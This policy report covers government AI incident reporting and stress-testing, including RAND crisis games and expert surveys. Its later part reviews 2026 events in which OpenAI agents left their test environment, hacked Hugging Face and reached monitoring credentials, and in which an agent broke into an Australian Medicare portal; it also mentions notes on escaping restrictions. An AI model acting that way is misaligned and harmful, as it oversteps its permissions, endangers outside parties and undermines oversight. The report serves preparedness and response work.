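The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. One example would be an agent that left its test environment to search for the answers. A near-miss creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, but no such incident occurs.

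"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. If a criminal hid instructions on a web page and the agent followed them, the agencies would not treat the result primarily as a control incident. The distinction is sensible for investigators, but officials may not know on the first day whether an attacker was involved. A register's trigger should cover both cases, and officials should classify the incident later.

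The definitions also leave out many capability surprises. In the hospital test, the model did what its testers asked, so the result would be neither a control incident nor a near-miss, however alarming it was. A government that relied on these reports alone could miss the kind of warning that gives it the most time.

After an incident, the agencies ask developers to preserve the model's weights, earlier saved versions and logs, including records of actions the system blocked. National Law Review adds that people should verify the key facts and cross-check them with AI models from a different family than the one involved. Before restarting, the developer should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. It should also record which risks it is accepting. A government could require the same record before lifting a restriction.

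Developers should notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. They should then file any legally required reports and voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, explaining what the agent did without permission and why. The government could spot a pattern in near-miss reports before anyone suffers harm. But a company has little to gain from volunteering an embarrassing failure that nobody else has noticed.

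The agencies leave severity scores for future work and ask developers to set their own criteria for now, so two companies could rate the same event differently. The security executive writing in TechRadar also objects that the agencies wrote the guidance for AI laboratories. He estimates that about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The duty to notify victims partly answers this objection, but victims would still need their own instructions from the government.

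### Legal deadlines for telling the government

Where the law requires a report, the deadline ranges from one day to more than two weeks. The table includes CIRCIA, an American cyber law, for comparison.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
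| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days, falling to 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Depends on rules that the EU has postponed |
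| CIRCIA, for critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | Not yet in effect |

The EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The duty to report incidents involving these systems depends on the same rules, so it will have little practical effect before then. The Omnibus did not postpone the separate reporting duty that has applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

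That duty has no deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice sets some. Developers that sign it agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach such as the theft of weights within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. The five-day limit improves on SB 53, which doesn't require developers to report a theft until it has caused harm, but it is still too late for a government that wants to act in the first week.

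US federal rules are further behind. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the final CIRCIA rule was still under White House review on 11 November, four years after Congress passed the law. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

Most of these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident or reasonably believes it has happened. A company that monitors its models badly can therefore comply with the law and still report months after the damage began. Because the duties apply to incidents, a dangerous test result on an unreleased model may not trigger any of them.

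The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergency preparedness, adds that "reporting is not response" and notes that the United States has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

### A 24-hour rule and other proposals

A broader American law could require developers to report every serious warning sign within a day. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes such a law for frontier models already available to the public. Before release, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose a national security risk. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument, immediately and within 24 hours at most.

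Suppose the developer had claimed that its model could not help someone without cyber security expertise find and exploit a software flaw. If a customer without that expertise used the model to do so, the developer would have to report the event even if the flaw had caused no damage. A government agency could then coordinate emergency containment, examine the model and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

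Ortega bases the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also treat near-misses or early signs of harm as incidents. The definition suits capability surprises better than the October practices do, because it covers a model that obeys its instructions but is too good at the task. Its weakness is that the developer writes the claims, so a company could reduce what it has to report by making fewer or vaguer ones. The agency would therefore need to approve the case before release. The proposal also leaves out unreleased models, although Ortega accepts that developers could write similar cases for models they use internally.

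RAND's Somani and colleagues are more cautious about mandatory reporting, recommending only that governments consider it. They want developers to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. They find no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response. Gruetzemacher (2026) also finds very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing it and making society more resilient.

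Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* describes a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The report examined how well the UK was prepared for several kinds of AI security incidents, including misuse by malicious actors and disruption to critical infrastructure. That range is closer to what a register has to cover than loss of control alone.

Ortega's 24-hour limit is the most useful of these ideas for the first day, because every later step depends on the government knowing that something has happened. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. A government that hears about such a system after 15 days may be too late to contain it.

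## How policies and plans are stress-tested

A policy stress test is a way to find out, before a crisis, whether officials could carry out a plan. A six-step plan for the first day might fail because AISI needs three days to get access to a model that it is supposed to check by hour 10, or because two departments each assume that the other is warning the hospitals. Bank regulators can do much of a stress test by calculation, as the US government did in 2009 when it tested whether the largest banks could survive a deeper recession. AI planners cannot calculate how ministers would react to a rogue AI model, so they put people through a simulated crisis, ask experts for their opinions or work through a scenario on paper.

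### Turning an entry into a test

The tester first fixes the scenario, including facts that the players will learn late or never. In the hospital example, the tester would decide how often the model succeeds in breaking in, whether other models can do the same, and what the developer leaves out of its first report. Without fixed facts, nobody could say afterwards whether the players had judged the situation correctly. The tester can take some of these facts from real attacks. Ma and Ummettala (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, want NATO to keep using Ukraine's experience of cyber and information campaigns to design exercises.

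The tester then releases the information in stages, because players who already know the ending will find it too easy to choose well. ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, did this in an exercise at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its facilitators' briefing, *AI & CYBER* (2025), which is marked "Do not distribute to the players", divides the scenario into three phases: attackers quietly gain access, opportunists strike, and a state-sponsored attacker appears. In one attack, the attacker poisons an AI system's training data and later triggers a hidden backdoor.

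During the session, a notetaker records each decision, who made it and when, and what information the players asked for. Afterwards the tester compares this record with the entry. The results below are illustrative.

| Scenario time | What the players learn | What the entry requires | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | An unreleased model broke into a test copy of the hospital software | Confirm receipt by hour 1 | The duty officer phones the developer within the hour |
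| Hour 2 | The developer is about to wipe its test machines | Preserve evidence by hour 3 | Nobody asks for the logs until hour 6 |
| Hour 8 | The developer sends its own, reassuring risk assessment | Verify the claim independently by hour 10 | AISI has no access to the model, so the lead relies on the developer |
| Hour 13 | A journalist calls about a rumour | Warn the hospitals by hour 16 | The health and science departments each expect the other to send the warning |

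These failures need different remedies. The players could have asked for the logs in time, so they need practice or a better checklist. AISI needs an agreement with the developer to get access to the model, and practice would not have changed that. The missing warning is a fault in the entry, because nobody wrote down which department should send it.

A tabletop exercise is a poor way to measure how long a step takes. Players can cover a week of events in two hours only because they say what they would do and the facilitator assumes it happens. The notetaker can record when somebody thought to ask the developer for the model, but not whether the developer would have answered the phone at 3 a.m. To learn how long these steps take, officials have to make the call, obtain the model and run the test.

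Larger exercises can test an official plan. In June 2026, more than 5,000 people took part in Cyber Europe, a two-day exercise about attacks on rail and maritime transport. According to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026), it was the first test of the EU's updated plan for cyber crises and of its Cybersecurity Reserve. The exercise was not specifically about AI, but unlike most of the AI games described below, it had an existing plan to test.

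### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND has run AI crisis games on a platform called Infinite Potential. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 games in about a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Each scenario combines an acute crisis with what *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) calls a signpost on the path to far more powerful AI.

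A game lasts two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many kinds of people. Between 10 and 16 players usually take the roles of the US president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse, and the players reconsider their first advice and decide again.

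*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such game, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, unknown attackers have hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading through computer systems worldwide.

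The players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for Chinese military action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI system, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Because it would be hard to do both, they looked for steps that would help in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. An entry could list these steps among its actions for the first 24 hours, since officials could take them before identifying the attacker.

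In all four runs, players wanted to switch off only the most dangerous machines. They doubted that the government could do this, and they did not know which machines were vulnerable. When they needed a list of infrastructure to protect, they resorted to the broad sectors defined by the Department of Homeland Security. They also wanted to attack the rogue agents but did not know how best to do it. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

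Some of these findings follow from how RAND designed the game. The designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so players were bound to want better ways to identify attackers. The players also wanted responses that turned out to be incompatible, and this finding is more informative because the designers did not dictate it.

Repeating the game also revealed problems that most groups missed. Players in every run proposed responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, but players in only one run pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the communications networks needed for this. Ranking problems by how often they came up would put this one near the bottom, although it could make most of the other plans useless.

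The players only loosely resembled a real National Security Council. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials, and the third had one official among its 12 players. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and its own analysts decided which issues in the notes had mattered most.

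The bigger limitation is that the players had no plan to test. They listed the response capabilities and playbooks they wished they had, which is a good way to start writing a register entry but does not show that the entry would work. Smith and colleagues intend to fix this in later runs, perhaps by giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly or a ready-made playbook to criticise.

Comparing groups with and without a playbook would be a much better test, but it would take more than a few games unless the difference was very large. Suppose four groups have the playbook and four do not. If all four with it warn the public in time and none of the others do, chance alone would produce that split about one time in 70. If three groups with the playbook and one without it succeed, chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to the playbook about one time in four.

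A later RAND report combined observations from 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, each using one of five scenarios. Two scenarios concerned energy, in Europe and in Korea, one concerned companies and civil society, and the other two were called Cyber Surprise and Remote Control. The players had to get through a period in which governments might lose public legitimacy, economies might become unstable and people might lose technical control of AI. A government has a better reason to build a response capability if players ask for it in several different crises than if they ask for it in only one.

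Many requests do depend on the scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game about AI and biological threats in which the suggestions included biological surveillance and early warning systems. The Robot Insurgency game would not show that these were missing.

In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited Americans' anger about losing jobs to AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran this game seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. RAND also concluded that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies, and recommended making clear who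 leads the response when a campaign crosses jurisdictions.

This gap between levels of government is plausible, but the game was a weak test of it. Everyone played a federal leader, and the participants RAND mentions include former federal officials, law students, academics and its own researchers. State emergency managers would know better whether federal agencies respond when they call.

Other game designers rely even more on impressions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI futures, over four years. Facilitators may notice patterns that a single group would miss, but they may also remember the most dramatic sessions best. RAND's notetakers on the Societal Warfare games used a standard template, which at least lets others compare sessions.

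### Senior officials in Europe and Canada

The three European sessions had more suitable players. RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, held one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials at each. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials played members of their country's cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the government had publicly backed and funded, to carry out large-scale cyber attacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

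The second turn is a good test of whether a plan depends on one company's cooperation. A government can pressure FlowGPT's developer to restrict its model, but it can't restrict the open-weight model that way. A register entry that looked adequate after the first turn might be useless after the second.

During the sessions, officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an unusually bad operational problem, and they wanted thresholds agreed in advance so they could spend that time responding. This supports putting a trigger in each entry, although the sessions did not test whether one would have shortened the debate. A future exercise could test this by giving only some groups a written threshold.

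The government's support for FlowGPT made it harder to act. Restricting the model would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company that the state regarded as a strategic asset. Planners should consider this when they choose a lead owner, because a department that has spent years promoting an AI company may be slow to accept that its product is dangerous. Another body should therefore be able to trigger the response.

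The officials also found that their agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide which systems to protect first. They preferred giving specific, practical information to the most exposed organisations over issuing a broad public warning or keeping quiet. They debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

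Experienced officials are better placed than analysts to know what a cabinet would find difficult. But there was only one session in each country, so any difference between countries could reflect who took part. The same organisers also designed all three sessions around one scenario.

Canada tried a less structured format. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five futures that they discussed:

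- AI progress stalls at roughly today's level.
- AI becomes much more advanced and mostly obeys its users, but society becomes vulnerable to failures and misuse.
- Two or more actors each control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people.
- One actor controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody can control a superintelligence.

Participants concluded that governments should start preparing for all of these scenarios, including the possibility that AI far exceeds human abilities within five years. They suggested limiting the use of AI in key military decisions and preventing anyone from developing superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, among other measures. These policies would take years to negotiate. The workshop helped officials consider which scenarios belong in a register, but it was not designed to show what the Privy Council Office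 would do at the start of a crisis.

The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. This lets officials speak more freely, but readers can't tell whether a recommendation came from an intelligence officer who would have to carry it out or from a company that would benefit from it.

### An expert panel in Australia

A survey can collect more opinions than a game, and testers can ask everyone the same questions. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns for stronger AI safety policy, used this approach in its AI Legislation Stress Test of August 2025. It offered the survey as an answer to the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body that had called for a pause on mandatory rules for high-risk AI until officials had worked out which risks existing regulators could not handle.

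Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on Australia's cyber security strategy, describes the panel as 64 people with expertise in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) adds that they came from leading universities, law firms and AI laboratories. Neither description explains how the organisers found these people, how many they invited or how many declined.

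For each of five threats, the experts answered three questions:

1. How adequate are the Australian government's current measures?
2. How likely is the threat to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years? "Moderate" begins at about nine deaths or A$20 million in economic cost.
3. How severe would the harm be if it happened?

| Threat | Current measures inadequate | At least moderate harm is likely (55% chance or more) | Harm would be significant or worse (over 40 deaths or A$200 million) |
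|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent does its task badly or invents results | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| An AI agent exceeds its authority | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| People misuse an open-weight model | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| AI gives people access to dangerous capabilities, such as making weapons | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| People lose control of an AI system | 93% | 18% | 74% |

The experts considered loss of control the least likely of the five threats and the one for which Australia was worst prepared. A government that prepared only for likely events would remain unprepared for it. More than half of the experts thought loss of control would be catastrophic, meaning more than 1,000 deaths or over A$20 billion in economic cost.

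The results could be misleading if people already worried about AI were more willing to take part. Suppose that Australian experts as a whole were evenly split on whether current measures were adequate. Those who thought them inadequate would have to be about 3.5 times as likely to join the panel as those who disagreed to produce the 78% result, and about 13 times as likely to produce the 93% result. A biased panel could therefore explain much of the 78% figure, but only an extreme bias could produce the 93% figure from an even split.

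The organisers' use of the likelihood figures also needs care. Their 2025 article in The Strategist, *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, says that AI is 40–50% likely to give people access to dangerous capabilities within five years, and that this would then kill between 201 and 1,000 Australians a year or cause A$2–20 billion in economic damage. But the experts gave the 40–50% figure for moderate or greater harm, which could mean ten deaths, not for more than 200 deaths.

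The survey is also less of a stress test than its name suggests. The experts judged whether government measures were adequate overall, but they did not trace how a particular law would work as a crisis unfolded. If 84% of them consider the measures inadequate, officials learn that there may be a problem, but not which power is missing or which agency would fail to use it. The scenarios have been published, and regulators are invited to repeat the exercise. A regulator could learn more from the scenarios by asking its own lawyers to name the legal power they would use at each point.

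Experts can also compare two policies directly. In an international study that the University of Queensland (2026) reported in June, experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe over the next five years. A catastrophe could be, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts put the chance above 10% for 18 of the risks if nobody took further action, but for only five if governments and companies adopted pragmatic mitigations.

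This comparison is more useful to a policymaker than a single rating of adequacy, since the same experts judge both futures. But the fall from 18 to five exaggerates small changes near the cut-off, because a risk that fell from 11% to 9% would count as much as one that fell from 40% to 1%. The mitigations are also untried, so the result shows only what experts expect them to achieve.

### The UK's five scenarios for 2030

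The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British departments a set of futures they can use without convening a group of players. Officials first produced such scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. They combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations, and removed those that made no sense. Experts then voted for the five of the remaining 13 that would be most varied and informative. The 2026 update follows the same method but treats job losses as a separate, sixth uncertainty.

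The office tells departments to ask what each scenario would mean for their area, how their policies would perform in it and what they would have to change. It also tells them to write more specific scenarios for their sector and test their plans against unexpected shocks. The office doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, which assume that the UK government doesn't intervene so that a department can add its own policy and see what difference it makes.

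The last column of the table below illustrates how officials might test one action, an order to delay the release of a dangerous model.

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | What it could mean for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows and security measures contain most harms | Officials rarely need the order and may forget how to use it |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but AI still causes considerable disruption and security measures struggle | The order achieves little if similar models are already free to download |
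| Augmented Growth | Progress continues and international standards keep most systems secure | The order works if other countries enforce the same standards |
| Transformation Economy | Progress continues, AI replaces many workers and most profits go abroad | A foreign developer may ignore the order, or stop serving British businesses that depend on it |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and poses severe risks | The model may do harm inside the company before anyone plans to release it |

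On this reading, the order is fully useful in only one or two of the five futures. Officials would want a second action that works even if the developer is abroad or the weights are public, such as protecting the hospitals directly. Robust decision making follows the same reasoning, but uses thousands of computer runs instead of five stories.

The five scenarios describe what the world might look like in 2030, but they don't cover the first hour of an emergency, when a duty officer has to respond. They are more useful for a register if officials imagine an entry's sudden event happening in each one. The results will still depend on who fills in the last column, because those people may have written the policy and want it to pass.

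### Scenario scrutiny

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which that policy makes the world better. The writer must keep asking what happens next, and whether any person, company or country in the story would do better by acting differently. If the writer can't produce such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

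Some people propose retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, as governments have done with earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project asks the writer to imagine that AI can do all office work. Displaced workers might retrain for manual jobs, but AI researchers could then solve robotics and automate those jobs too. A writer who has to describe each step will notice this problem sooner than one who argues from history.

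Planners could apply the same questions to a register. Suppose an entry relies on a developer voluntarily postponing a dangerous model. The writer would have to explain why the company would still hold the model back if a competitor launched a similar one the following week. If the only explanation is goodwill, the entry needs a legal power or an agreement that covers both companies.

The AI Futures Project admits that writing a detailed story can make people too confident in it or too attached to one future. A proposal may work in one story and fail in another, so the choice of story can decide the result. The group tests legal liability for AI developers in a story where the United States and China are racing and an AI system may already be out of control. It finds that liability does nothing to help there, but concedes that it might work better if the main danger were criminals misusing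 AI. Asking an opponent of the policy to write a second story would make it harder to choose only a story that favors the policy.

### Where the results agree

The American and European games both suggest that governments need their own technical experts. The Robot Insurgency players wanted a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar model. European officials did not want to depend on a developer's account of its own risks. In Australia, Good Ancestors recommended an AI safety institute for the same reason, although this was the organisers' proposal and was not among the survey questions.

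The results also consistently show that responsibility is unclear. After its societal warfare games, RAND recommended naming leads, and the Australian survey's lead author said its main lesson was that no regulator was dealing with the risks of general-purpose AI. Unlike a survey, a game can show players losing time because nobody knows who should decide. International cooperation comes up in the American, European and Canadian exercises, usually with the warning that governments can't arrange it from scratch during a crisis.

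This agreement would be stronger evidence if the tests were fully independent. RAND designed the American games and helped to design the European ones, using the same "Day After" format. Some experts also worked on more than one project. Alexander Saeri, for instance, co-wrote the paper on Intelligence Rising and contributed to the Australian survey. People who design AI crisis tests are also likely to think governments are unprepared for such a crisis.

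The recommendation to build technical expertise deserves more confidence than the others because the weakness it addresses has already appeared in real events. METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol even with OpenAI's cooperation, so a government without its own testers would have had to rely on OpenAI's claims.

### Whether any test has changed a policy

There is no known documented case of an AI policy changing because of one of these tests. The Government Office for Science says that departments used its earlier scenarios to stress-test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand, which shows that officials found them helpful. To show that the scenarios changed a policy, a department would have to publish what it had planned, what it learned from the test and what it did differently.

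The closest case is the US government's first tabletop exercise on an attack against an AI system, which CISA held at Microsoft's offices in Virginia in June 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) says participants told reporters that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. A short blog post, *CISA and JCDC Host AI Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise* (2025), reports that more than 50 experts took part in the four-hour session, and that CISA was using lessons from it and a second exercise in San Francisco to write a playbook for AI security incidents. This is weak evidence from a secondary source, and it does not identify any step that the exercises changed.

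The survey's main recommendation was that Australia pass an AI Act, as Good Ancestors had called for. But the government's later National AI Plan left out the mandatory rules for high-risk AI that the government had earlier proposed, as Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* noted. The government also decided to set up an AI safety institute, which was about to launch in January 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). Good Ancestors had recommended one, but so had others, and there is no evidence that the survey influenced the decision.

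The survey could not have settled the argument about an AI Act, because an expert can believe that current measures are inadequate and still doubt that a new act would improve them. The University of Queensland (2026) reported in January that the Productivity Commission wanted AI-specific regulation only as a "last resort", because badly designed rules could slow innovation and existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination might be enough. To answer the commission, testers would have to run the same scenario under the existing laws and under the proposed act, and compare what officials could do in each case.

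The AI Futures Project changed its own priorities while writing a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development. Its staff realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They revised the earlier part of the story to include an emergency programme to develop that technology, and gave the work more weight in their present-day recommendations. The change is well documented, but it affected a think tank's proposals rather than a government's plans.

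Officials may also run a good exercise and then leave the plan unchanged, as British officials did after Exercise Alice. A register makes this harder if every failed test leads to a specific change, with someone responsible for it and a date. In the hospital example, officials would write into the entry that the health department sends the warning. They would then replay that part of the crisis with different players to see whether the warning goes out by hour 16.

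## What the events of 2026 showed about response times

Real events can show how long each step of a response takes, which tabletop exercises can't measure. Four events in 2026 served as unplanned tests. Two were new models with unusually strong hacking abilities, Claude Mythos Preview in April and GPT-6 Astra in August. In the other two, in June and July, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian Medicare website and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. For each event, the dates that matter are when it happened, when somebody detected it, when a government learned of it and when a government acted.

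### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The British government could independently check the company's claims about the model. AISI had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and had tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two tests. In the first, models had to break into practice systems and retrieve hidden "flags". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, called The Last Ones, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus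 4.6, completed 16.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But its results were still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so an attacker with more computing power might get further.

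About a month later, AISI tested a newer version. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much almost one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that simulation before. According to The Decoder, the newest models had by then saturated AISI's test suite, which makes further progress hard to measure. A register entry should require a new test for each new version, or officials may plan around a model that its developer has already improved.

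| Date | Government reaction |
|---|---|
| 7 April | The US Treasury secretary meets the heads of the largest banks |
| April | AISI publishes its results and advises organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs |
| May | AISI publishes its results for the newer version |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| August | US agencies finish the testing framework that the order required |

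The United States contacted its banks on the first day but took 56 days to issue an order and almost four months to finish a testing framework. Britain already had the tests, but it is less clear how quickly the rest of its government reacted. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK Safety Institute Finds Claude Mythos Can Execute Autonomous Enterprise Cyber Attacks* says that the business secretary "reportedly" issued an emergency advisory to company leaders, which is weak evidence.

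Australia's Home Affairs department told government agencies to fix basic security problems and said they did not need access to the most advanced models to stay protected (iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). This advice was reasonable because AISI's test had shown a danger mainly to weakly defended systems.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber abilities. It confirmed this on 1 September and began releasing the model on 3 September. Governments therefore had 27 days between the first public warning and the start of the release, but only two days after the danger was confirmed. A government that waited for confirmation would have had almost no time to warn hospitals or banks. One that used graded alerts could have started a watch on 7 August and spent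 the next three weeks getting the test data and running its own tests.

It is hard to establish what governments did in those 27 days. Secrecy around the voluntary US testing framework makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the NSA tested Astra under it, or what any tests showed.

A full 30-day review that began on 7 August would have ended on 6 September, three days after the release began, although officials may have started earlier or needed less time. The government could publish the start and end dates of each review without revealing how it tests models. Outsiders could then at least check whether a review ended before the model's release.

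Six days after the release began, OpenAI said the United States needed mandatory national safety requirements because voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models in July when some of its agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

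| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 July | An agent first tries to leave the test environment |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the attack and stops it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system has hacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI investigates suspicious activity in its own network and starts cancelling stolen credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely source |
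| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | Fox Business reports that the White House is monitoring the incident |

Hugging Face detected the attack long before OpenAI, which had developed the AI agent responsible. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. An OpenAI spokeswoman said their report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

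Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Hugging Face were first in contact. Satter and colleagues put it on or around 20 July. According to OpenAI's version, given by Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected it. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

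OpenAI might have caught the problem much earlier. Otto (2026) reports that the company traced the agents' underlying behaviour to May. Satter and colleagues describe earlier warning signs, including notes that told agents how to free themselves from OpenAI's restrictions, but could not establish whether these were connected to the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but the company was not using them where the agents were running.

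According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. The agents may therefore have had access to the systems meant to record them, so investigators could not safely rely on OpenAI's logs alone.

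Little is known about what the US government did in the first days. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was following events, and the FBI declined to comment. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside reviewers, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so their 91-page report did not examine why OpenAI took another week to identify its agents.

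Hugging Face's first announcement was incomplete but useful, because it prompted OpenAI to get in touch. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company added a detailed timeline on 27 July and on 30 July corrected what it had said about third parties, whom early notices can wrongly implicate.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. The agent retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

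Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament on 23 November. The times below are Australian, so the breach falls on 19 June.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old test and training runs |
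| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 14 September | Staff begin to check whether the weakness is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it, tell the Australian Signals Directorate at 5.26 p.m. and take the portal offline at 6 p.m. |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
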